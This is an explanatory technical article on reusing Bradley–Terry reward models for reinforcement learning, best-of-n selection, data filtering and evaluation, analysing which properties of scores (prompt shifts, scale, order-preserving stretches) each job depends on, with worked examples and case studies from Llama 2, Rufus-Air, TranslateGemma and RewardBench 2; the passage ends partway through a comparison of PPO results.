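# Reusing learned reward models in roles they were never fitted for

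## What is a reward model, and what jobs is it given?

A reward model is a neural network r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number for how good the answer is. Developers of language models usually fit it to human choices between answers and then use it in place of the people who made those choices, since it can grade millions of answers at little cost. Reward models are a core part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known through ChatGPT. The language model being trained, which produces the answers, is called the policy.

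A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, so it has uses beyond training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists data filtering and choosing among several candidate answers alongside reinforcement learning. Many teams also use the scores to evaluate the finished system. A single project often uses one reward model for several of these jobs, although its developers fitted it to only one kind of comparison.

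### Fitting a reward model to pairs

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers add a small linear layer to a language model to turn its internal state at the last token of an answer into one number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls the result a Bradley–Terry reward model, after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons.

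The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item has a positive strength, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score, the probability that an annotator prefers answer y_c (the chosen one) to y_r (the rejected one) becomes

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

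The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). Fitting adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs, which is the same as making the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1.0, the predicted preference probability is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, that choice's predicted probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.0, so the probability and loss stay the same. The gradient of the loss (the direction in which training pushes the scores) pushes the chosen score up exactly as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. It therefore exerts no net push on the level the two scores share, which is whatever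 the network's weights happen to produce.

In the common variants, the loss still depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Some developers subtract a margin from the score gap, so that the model must score two answers further apart when annotators strongly preferred one. Others have annotators rank several answers to one prompt and fit the model to the whole ranking at once.

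### Other models that grade answers

Several other kinds of model grade answers, and we can call them all "scorers". A process reward model grades each step of a worked solution, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. The user then combines the step scores, for instance by taking their mean or minimum. A trained verifier, which Lambert calls an outcome reward model, estimates the probability that an answer is correct. It is trained on single solutions labeled right or wrong, so it doesn't need pairs. A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to compare two answers or rate one.

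Machine translation has its own version of the reward model, the learned metric. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's MetricX as a regression model that predicts a translation's quality score from the source text, a reference translation or both. Its developers fit it to human ratings of individual translations. The loss therefore depends on the level of the scores, as a verifier's does, and penalizes scores that are uniformly too high.

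Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models perform the same task under different names. In one small test, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on the hard translation pairs of a reward-model benchmark. It ordered 86% of the English-to-Chinese pairs correctly, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but 59% of the Chinese-to-English pairs, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. Reuse also predates RLHF. In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems directly on metrics that counted words shared with a reference text, and some of these systems produced disfluent text that scored highly.

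### Four jobs and the comparisons they make

In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the scorer grades the answers, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make answers that score above a baseline more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, gets its baseline from an additional network, the value model, which is trained to predict the reward still to come given the prompt and the answer so far. PPO makes an answer more likely if it scores above this prediction and less likely if it scores below it.

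Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, then usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 3, 2, 1 and −2, the mean is 1 and the differences are +2, +1, 0 and −3, so the policy moves towards the first two answers and away from the last.

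Both algorithms commonly run with a KL penalty. The developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before training and subtract from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current policy's output probabilities have moved from the copy's:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient β sets how many points of score offset each unit of distance from the starting model, so the size of score gaps matters here as well as their order.

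In best-of-n, the system samples n answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. All the comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, as they were when the reward model was fitted. If developers then fine-tune a model on the selected answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling.

Data filtering starts from a pool of answers to many prompts. A threshold filter keeps every answer that scores above a fixed number. A top-fraction filter ranks the whole pool by score and keeps a set fraction from the top. For example, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) keeps the K = round(qN) highest-scoring of N answers, with q at 30% in its main tests. This may rank a soup recipe against an explanation of tax law, whereas best-of-n and Bradley–Terry fitting only compare answers to the same prompt.

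Evaluations commonly report either a win rate or a mean score over a test set. To compute a win rate, the evaluator gives two systems the same prompts and counts how often the first system's answer scores higher, or how often a judge prefers it. This uses only the order of the answers within each prompt. If two systems answer the same prompts, the difference between their mean scores is the average of the within-prompt gaps, which treats a point as worth the same on every prompt. If the prompts differ, the comparison is between raw score levels.

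### Llama 2: two reward models, several jobs

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight chat models, describes an early case of reuse in unusual detail. The team collected over a million human comparisons and fitted two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims can conflict. It collected the comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered some on answers from the latest policy, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was fitted to. On Meta's own helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model's pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs it put in the right order, was 63.2%. Accuracy ranged from 80.7% where annotators had called one answer significantly better to 54.7% where they saw hardly any difference.

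The team first used these reward models for rejection sampling. At each stage it sampled several answers per prompt from the most recent 70-billion-parameter policy, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned on the selected answers. It also trained the smaller policies on these answers. Rejection sampling was the only method through the fourth of five RLHF versions. After that, the team followed it with PPO, using a KL penalty.

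The PPO reward was the safety model's score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so most of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. Even inside the training reward, then, a model fitted to pairs of answers was used as a threshold filter, with one cut-off for all prompts.

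The team also used the reward models to choose which versions of the policy to keep. To save money and time, it first checked how much each candidate improved its scores from the latest reward models, and used human raters only for major versions. This requires the score of a single answer to be meaningful without comparison to another answer, so the team had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale and compared the ratings with the rewards. *Llama 2* reports good overall agreement and cites it as support for using the reward on single answers, even though the reward models were trained with a pairwise loss.

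Another worry was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy had been trained to raise these scores, so higher scores might no longer mean better answers. To check, the team trained a second, more general reward model on a range of open preference datasets and looked for divergence between its scores and those of the main reward models. They had seen none, and suggested that the regular updates might be preventing it. The check was weaker than one using an unrelated measure, because Meta's main reward models were also trained partly on open preference data.

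Meta also used other judges to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, because its own reward model might favour its own policy. GPT-4 gave Llama 2-Chat a smaller advantage than Meta's reward models did, but the latest version still had a win rate above 60%. Human raters, using a different and larger set of prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties.

### Reuse in recent systems

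Reward models are still reused. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe for training an assistant from an open base model. In the last stage, the team used one open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for three jobs. They compared three candidate datasets by scoring the chosen and rejected answers in each, used the model as the reward for GRPO, and tracked its score on held-out prompts every five training steps. The final win rates came from a separate prompted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

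Score levels can differ widely between datasets. In one dataset even the rejected answers averaged 12.08, while in another the chosen answers averaged −4.23. The team cautions that Bradley–Terry scores have no shared zero across datasets and that these averages should not be used to rank the datasets. Yet its own training reward penalized overlong answers only when the raw score was positive, so whether a long answer lost points depended on where the reward model's zero fell for that prompt.

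In translation, the same metric can be used to select training data, provide a reward and evaluate the finished system. The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes using MetricX-24 for all three. The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate a million source texts per language pair twice, once with the most probable wording and once with random sampling. It kept the sources where MetricX-24 rated the sampled version furthest above the other, which required comparing score gaps across different sources. For each source it kept, the team generated 128 translations and used MetricX-24 to select the best for the training data. MetricX-24 was then one of five rewards in reinforcement learning. It was also the first metric in the results table, where the largest model's error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09, averaged over 55 language pairs.

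For the same model, the score on COMET22, a learned metric that was not among the rewards, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators found improvements in seven of ten language pairs, but no gain in translations into German and a decline in those from Japanese into English.

*TableGPT-R1* (2025), which presents a model for questions about tables, uses its reward system to screen the answers in the training data and to estimate how hard each question is by scoring five answers from the current model. Some researchers now plan for reuse from the start. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pairwise format for its benchmark of tool-using agents partly because the same pairs can train reward models and support best-of-n ranking and filtering. The reports cover chat, translation, data analysis and agents, and none describes the practice as unusual, but they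 are too few to show how common it is across the industry.

Reusing a reward model is practical because it takes a lot of work to build and little to run again. But pairwise fitting constrains only the gap between scores for answers to the same prompt, while several of the jobs compare scores in other ways. For example, if two answers to one prompt score 2.0 and 1.0, and two answers to another score 0.5 and −0.5, a filter that keeps the top half of the pool keeps both answers to the first prompt. Adding 3 to both scores for the second prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the best-of-two winners, but the filter now keeps both answers to the second prompt and discards both answers to the first.

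## Which properties of a score does each job depend on?

Adding 3 to one prompt's scores changed what the filter kept, and the same test works for any job. If a known change to the scores changes the job's result, the job depends on a property that the change altered.

### Three ways to change a score

A prompt shift adds a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. It preserves the order of the answers to each prompt and the gaps between their scores, but can change how scores compare across prompts.

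Rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number λ. This preserves the order of scores, both within and across prompts, and multiplies the gap between any two scores by λ.

An order-preserving stretch replaces each score r with m(r), where m is a strictly increasing function such as the exponential. It can make some gaps between scores grow more than others. For example, the exponential turns the evenly spaced scores 1, 2 and 3 into about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. A change of scale is the special case in which all gaps grow by the same factor.

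### What pairwise fitting leaves open

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels for every pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions have the same average loss on any training set, so no amount of pairwise data can distinguish them.

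A real reward model's levels aren't arbitrary, since the network computes every score with the same weights and may learn something about quality across prompts. But the loss doesn't constrain those levels, whereas a regression loss does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that a loss on the squared distance between score and rating pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating.

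The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scale of the scores, and when annotators sometimes disagree, a particular scale minimizes it. Suppose three in four annotators prefer one answer to another. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.75, which requires a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the gap doubles, the predicted probability becomes 0.90 and the average loss rises from 0.56 to 0.65. But if every recorded choice agrees with the model's order, a larger scale always lowers the loss, so the final scale depends on when training stops and on any penalty on large weights.

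*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Error-free choices reveal only the order of two options, while noisy choices can also reveal how far apart they are, through the frequency of "mistakes". The result relies heavily on the assumed form of the noise and on unlimited data. Most preference datasets have few labels per pair, so the scale of a fitted reward model is less certain than the theorem might suggest.

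### Reinforcement learning depends on gaps

If the policy could take any form, the best one under a KL penalty towards the frozen starting model π₀ would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

Each answer's probability under the frozen model is scaled up or down according to its score, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1.

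A prompt shift multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels and the optimal policy stays the same. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates this lemma from *Direct Preference Optimization*, along with a second lemma that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences. Pairwise fitting leaves c(x) undetermined, but this job does not depend on it.

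If three answers are equally likely under the frozen model and have scores of 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same policy, because each is higher by the same 2.5 points.

Multiplying the scores by λ replaces r/β with λr/β, which is the same as dividing β by λ. Doubling the three scores or halving β changes the probabilities to 87%, 12% and 2%. A β that suits one reward model may therefore be far too large or too small for another that ranks answers identically.

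A stretch changes the optimum, and in general no choice of β can undo the change. For example, the scores 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 are equivalent to 3, 2 and 1 before a stretch. If developers exponentiate the first set before training, the probabilities become 63%, 22% and 15%. If they exponentiate the second, the best answer gets more than 99.99%.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that any non-linear transformation of a Bradley–Terry reward is sensitive to the undetermined constant c(x). The paper still argues for one, the log-sigmoid, because it rewards improving a poor answer more than improving a good one. To use such a transformation safely, developers first need to fix a zero for each prompt. They can subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels c(x).

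### What happens in actual training steps

PPO and GRPO move towards the optimum in small steps. In the basic policy-gradient method behind both, each step weights the gradient of an answer's log-probability by its score. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the shift contributes

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,c(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

A prompt shift c(x) does not change the average step, but it adds noise when the batch is small. PPO removes this noise only as far as its value model predicts c(x) accurately.

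GRPO removes the shift exactly. Adding c(x) to every answer's score in a group also raises the group mean by c(x), so each score's distance from the mean stays the same. GRPO then divides these distances by the group's standard deviation. For the earlier scores of 3, 2, 1 and −2, the standard deviation is about 1.87, and the advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Doubling all four scores doubles both the distances and the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. Without the division, the advantages would double, which would change their balance against the KL penalty as much as halving β.

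Stretching the scores can even reverse the direction of a GRPO update for an answer. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and −2 have a mean of 1, so the update moves the policy towards the second-best answer. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 0.1, with a mean of 7.6. The second-best answer is now slightly below the mean, so the update moves the policy away from it, even though the ranking of the four answers hasn't changed.

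A constant added to the scores cancels out only if every answer receives it once and the reward formula doesn't depend on the absolute score. When developers sum a process reward model's step scores, a constant added to each step favours longer solutions if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. Llama 2's safety cut-off and Rufus-Air's length penalty both depended on the absolute score.

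Scale also matters when developers add rewards together. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI method that adds weighted rule features to a helpfulness model's score:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Most of the features φ_i are a language model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the answer is true, for instance that it contains judgmental language. The team fits the weights so that the total reward ranks example answers correctly. Suppose the helpfulness model scores compliance with a dangerous request 1 point above a refusal, while the rules favour the refusal by 1.5 points. The total then favours the refusal by 0.5. If another helpfulness model ranked answers the same way but on twice the scale, the total would favour compliance by 0.5. A new helpfulness model would therefore generally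 need new weights, even if its pairwise accuracy were the same.

### Best-of-n depends only on order within a prompt

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use a formula that makes this explicit. Let C(x, y) be the share of the policy's own answers to x that score below y. If there are no ties, the probability that best-of-n returns y is

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y\mid x)=n\,\pi(y\mid x)\,C(x,y)^{\,n-1}.$$

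Any of the n samples could be y, and the other n − 1 must all score lower for y to be returned. With n = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile is 2.9 times as likely to be returned as it is with a single draw, and an answer at the median is half as likely.

The score enters the formula only through C, the answer's rank. Shifting, rescaling or stretching the scores doesn't change the rank, even if the stretch differs from prompt to prompt. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same winner as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

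The formula also shows how best-of-n differs from reinforcement learning. Since C^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log C), best-of-n has the same output distribution as KL-regularised training with log C as the score and β = 1/(n − 1). Differences in log C depend on how the reward model ranks outputs, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses the differences between the rewards themselves. Two reward models with the same ranking therefore always select the same output in best-of-n, but can train quite different policies.

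*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking, so its scores can be any increasing transformation of the true reward. It therefore proposes ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley–Terry fitting. Preserving the ranking is sufficient for best-of-n. For KL-regularised training, it is sufficient only if developers replace the scores with ranks or another quantity that increasing transformations leave unchanged. Otherwise, the optimal policy depends on which increasing transformation the model learned.

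### Filtering depends on levels across prompts

The table below shows true quality and score for three answers to each of two prompts.

| | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, true quality | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Prompt A, score | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Prompt B, true quality | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt B, score | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Within each prompt, the scores put every pair of answers in the right order, and every gap between scores equals the true gap in quality. Best-of-three therefore returns the answers of quality 8 and 4, and a policy trained on these scores has the same optimum as one trained on true quality.

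If a filter keeps the three highest-scoring answers of the six, it keeps all three of B's. Their mean quality is 3, where 7 was possible. Choosing three answers at random would give 5 on average, so the filter is worse than chance. Of the 15 pairs of answers, the scores rank all six within-prompt pairs correctly and all nine cross-prompt pairs incorrectly. This reward model would get 100% on a benchmark that tests only within-prompt pairs.

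The error is entirely a prompt shift. Each of A's scores is 7.5 below true quality, and each of B's is 1 below. If developers add 6.5 to A's scores, the filter keeps the best three answers, and the results of best-of-n and KL-regularised training don't change.

A change of scale, or a stretch that is the same for all prompts, doesn't affect a top-fraction filter, because it preserves the order of the whole pool. A threshold filter also depends on the scores' actual values, because its cut-off is a fixed number. Developers have to move the cut-off whenever the scores change, and a cut-off chosen for one reward model is generally meaningless for another. In the example, a cut-off of 0 keeps all of B's answers and only the best of A's.

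Some filters avoid the problem by comparing answers within a prompt. Rejection sampling, for example, requires the same properties of a score as best-of-n. The TranslateGemma team ranked prompts by score gap. A prompt shift cancels in each gap, but a stretch can change which gaps are largest.

### Mean scores depend on what a point is worth

Suppose two systems answer the same two prompts. The first system scores 2 on both, and the second scores 0 and 3.5, so the first has the higher mean, 2.0 against 1.75. Exponentiating the scores changes the means to 7.4 and 17.1, which reverses the ranking. The win rate stays at 50%, since each system wins on one prompt.

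Neither mean is right just because of how the developers computed it. The comparison depends on whether the second system's gain of 1.5 on one prompt makes up for its loss of 2 on the other. Knowing the order of the answers isn't enough to decide this. Score gaps of the same size must represent the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale and on every prompt.

A prompt shift doesn't affect this comparison as long as both systems answer the same prompts. Adding 5 to both systems' scores on one of two prompts raises both means by 2.5. If the systems answer different prompts, the shifts no longer cancel. In the filtering example, a system tested only on prompt A would average −0.5 and one tested only on prompt B would average 2, even though the answers to A are 4 points better on average.

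Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with 20 assignments, each giving five language models different mixes of prompts. The ranking by mean score differed from the ranking on the full prompt set in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments, depending on the reward model. The same problem arises when developers plot the average reward of each training batch. If the prompts change between batches, the curve reflects both improvements in the policy and differences between prompts, which is a reason to track a fixed set of held-out prompts.

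### The jobs compared

The table below collects the results. In the stretch column, m is the same function for all prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a similar list that covers only prompt shifts.

| Job | Prompt shift: r + c(x) | Change of scale: λr | Stretch: m(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fitting | No effect | Changes the loss | Changes the loss |
| Training with a KL penalty | No effect on the optimum | Same as dividing β by λ | Changes the optimum |
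| GRPO advantages | No effect | No effect if divided by the group's standard deviation; otherwise multiplied by λ | Changes them, sometimes in sign |
| Adding other rewards to the score | No effect on the optimum | Changes the balance between rewards | Changes the balance between rewards |
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Top-fraction filter | Can change the kept set | No effect | No effect |
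| Threshold filter with a fixed cut-off | Can change the kept set | Can change the kept set | Can change the kept set |
| Filter that ranks prompts by score gap | No effect | No effect | Can change the kept set |
| Win rate on shared prompts | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Mean scores on shared prompts | No effect on the difference | Multiplies the difference by λ | Can reverse the ranking |
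| Mean scores on different prompts | Can reverse the ranking | Multiplies the difference by λ | Can reverse the ranking |

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to stretches in the score but not to shifts. The reverse is true of top-fraction filtering, as long as the stretch is the same for every prompt. Success in one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence that the same score suits the other. If the stretch differs from prompt to prompt, only best-of-n and the win rate are certain to give unchanged results.

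### The general theory of reward invariance

Skalse and colleagues provide a general test for whether training data are sufficient for a particular use. They treat the data source as a function f that turns the true reward R into data, and the use as a function g that turns a reward into a result, such as a policy. With unlimited data, a learner can find a reward R′ that fits the data perfectly, so that f(R′) = f(R), but it may not be R itself. The data are sufficient if

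$$f(R')=f(R)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R')=g(R)$$

for every pair of reward functions.

Here f(R) is the set of preference probabilities between answers to the same prompt, and the rewards that fit them equally well are those of the form R + c(x). If g returns the optimal policy under a KL penalty, all these rewards give the same policy, so the condition holds. The condition fails if g returns the top 30% of a pool, because adding c(x) can change which items are selected. Collecting more pairs of the same kind can't fix this, since the test already assumes unlimited data.

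Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves through a series of states and collects rewards. Potential shaping is an important way of changing those rewards. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's potential and a final term that discounting shrinks towards zero. If the starting state is a prompt, its potential therefore acts as a prompt shift.

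Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between complete paths determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, except for the rewards of moves that can never occur. For language models, this would leave one undetermined constant for all prompts instead of one for each. Their comparisons can involve two paths with different starting states, whereas annotators of language models compare answers to the same prompt. The information about levels is therefore missing because of how developers collect pairs. Comparisons across prompts could in principle supply it, if people can make them reliably.

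Another of their theorems shows that two data sources that leave different things undetermined leave less uncertainty together than either does alone. For example, pairwise comparisons determine the differences between scores within each prompt but not their overall level. A single accurate rating per prompt sets that level, so the two sources together would determine every score, though the rating alone would leave the differences unknown.

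Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use the same kind of invariance to measure how far apart two reward functions are. They treat two functions as equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor and potential shaping, because such functions always have the same optimal policies. Their EPIC distance first converts each function to a standard form that removes the shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions:

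$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent functions and at most 1. For single answers to prompts, putting a function in standard form means subtracting each prompt's mean score. In the filtering example, this turns both true quality and the scores into 1, 0 and −1 for each prompt. The EPIC distance between true quality and the scores is therefore 0, even though filtering by the scores selects the three worst answers. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to predict how well a reward function trains a policy, so this result is not a flaw in EPIC.

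A small EPIC distance provably limits the loss in true return from training on the wrong reward, provided that the chosen transitions cover what the trained policies do. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound", a stricter standard that requires the limit to be proportional to the range of returns that policies can achieve. EPIC also ignores scale, so it can't detect the mismatch with β that arises under a KL penalty.

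Gleave and colleagues also explain why a well-behaved policy is weak evidence that its reward function is correct. Suppose users prefer state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent still goes to A and appears to work. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option. Similarly, a reward model can train a good policy and still misjudge answers that the policy rarely had to choose between, and those answers may matter in another job.

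### Two kinds of calibration

Papers often call reward models well or poorly calibrated without saying what the scores should agree with. Score gaps are calibrated when they match preference rates. For example, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 73% of pairs with a score gap of 1.0. Score levels are calibrated when answers with the same score have the same average quality, whatever the prompt.

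A prompt shift keeps gaps calibrated but can leave levels uncalibrated, as in the filtering example. Doubling all scores does the reverse. A gap of 1.0 becomes 2.0, which raises the predicted preference rate from 73% to 88%, but answers that had equal scores still do. Neither change affects pairwise accuracy, so measuring it can't reveal either problem.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for ranking answers to the same prompt. Suppose prompts A and B have three answers each, and all of A's are better than any of B's. A scorer gives every answer the average quality for its prompt, so A's answers all score 7 and B's all score 3. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and a filter that keeps the top three of the six answers makes the best possible choice. But best-of-n would have to pick among A's answers at random.

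The Llama 2 team checked reward model scores against seven-point ratings, which was closer to a test of score levels than of the gaps between scores. But good agreement over a whole test set can hide errors on particular kinds of prompt.

Balashankar and colleagues use "calibrated" in another sense. They call a reward model perfectly calibrated if each answer's score equals its rank C(x, y) among the policy's answers to the same prompt. They used a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 answers to each of 10 randomly chosen test prompts. In their scatter plot of score against rank, most prompts depart clearly from the straight line that perfect calibration would give, and the size of the departure varies by prompt. They don't report a summary statistic.

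The same difference in score can mean a large change in rank on one prompt and a small change on another. With a single β, training then pushes harder on some prompts than on others. This may be appropriate, since the true quality of answers may also vary much more on some prompts. The plot can't distinguish real differences in spread from errors in the reward model, and 10 prompts are too few to estimate how common large departures are.

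To fix this, they train on ranks. Before training, they score 100 answers from the starting model for each prompt. During training, they replace each new answer's score with the share of those 100 answers that score lower. For any one prompt, the estimated rank is within about 0.14 of the true rank with 95% probability. Training on ranks makes reinforcement learning insensitive to all three changes, as best-of-n is.

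In their experiments, training on ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than several other methods on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, and matched the best of them on summarisation. The win rates came from a larger reward model that agreed with human choices about 77% of the time. The drawback of using ranks is that they discard the size of the gaps between scores, so a prompt with 100 nearly identical answers gets the same spread of rewards as a prompt where some answers are excellent and others useless.

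Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, compared calibration with accuracy for the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Most of that benchmark consists of prompts with four answers, one of them correct. A reward model's four scores can be turned into a probability that answer i is the best one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

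Thies and colleagues sorted these probabilities into ten bins and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of its answers that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average size of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt cancels in the formula, so the error depends on the gaps between scores, not their levels.

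The better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, and calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with the overall leaderboard score. The correlation was strongest for Focus, which tests whether a model can spot off-topic answers, and for Safety. It was weakest for Math and for Precise Instruction Following, which tests whether answers obey exact constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small error can make an answer in these two categories fail completely, which makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

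The paper's appendix gives the probability as each raw score divided by the sum of the raw scores, without exponentials. Probabilities computed this way would depend on the prompt shift and could be negative. The omission may be a slip, because the statistical model the paper names requires positive strengths, and the paper notes elsewhere that networks usually output the logarithms of these strengths. If the paper did use the formula as printed, its calibration results would be hard to interpret.

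The comparison also covers only one benchmark, where "correct" means matching the benchmark's label, not how often people prefer an answer. The comparison gives some reason to expect that an accurate reward model will have reasonable gaps between scores, which matter for reinforcement learning and for mean scores. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on language model training to future work.

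## Does a model that ranks answers well also train a policy well?

A reward model could pick good answers in best-of-n and still train a policy badly, because reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Several groups have tested this by comparing reward models' accuracy with how well they perform in use.

### The same reward models in best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, with how well the models worked for both picking answers and training policies. To test picking, known as best-of-n, they took prompts from seven public tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, and used each of 113 reward models to pick one answer per prompt. The reward models'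 benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average results of their picks, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line.

The team chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got more of their 16 attempts right, so it mattered less which attempt a reward model picked. The 0.87 figure therefore applies when the candidate answers vary in quality.

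The PPO experiments trained the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models, then averaged each resulting model's scores on nine tests. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but fitted to flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
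| Fitted only to a different set of prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

In the top row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points and PPO results by 1.2. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a reward model with a benchmark score of only 55.5. The Tulu developers had reached 60.3 by training on the same preference data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), so the data, the policy or the nine tests may limit the result to about 60, whichever reward model the team uses. The nine reward models could therefore differ in quality even though their PPO results are similar.

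The bottom row is the clearest case of good ranking and poor training. Its three reward models had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results of the 17, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. One pair of runs isolates the starting model as the cause. The two reward models shared the same data, learning rate and number of epochs (passes over the data), but one started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and the other from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The one that started from the Instruct model scored higher in best-of-16 (56.4 against 53.8) but lower after PPO (54.5 against 60.4).

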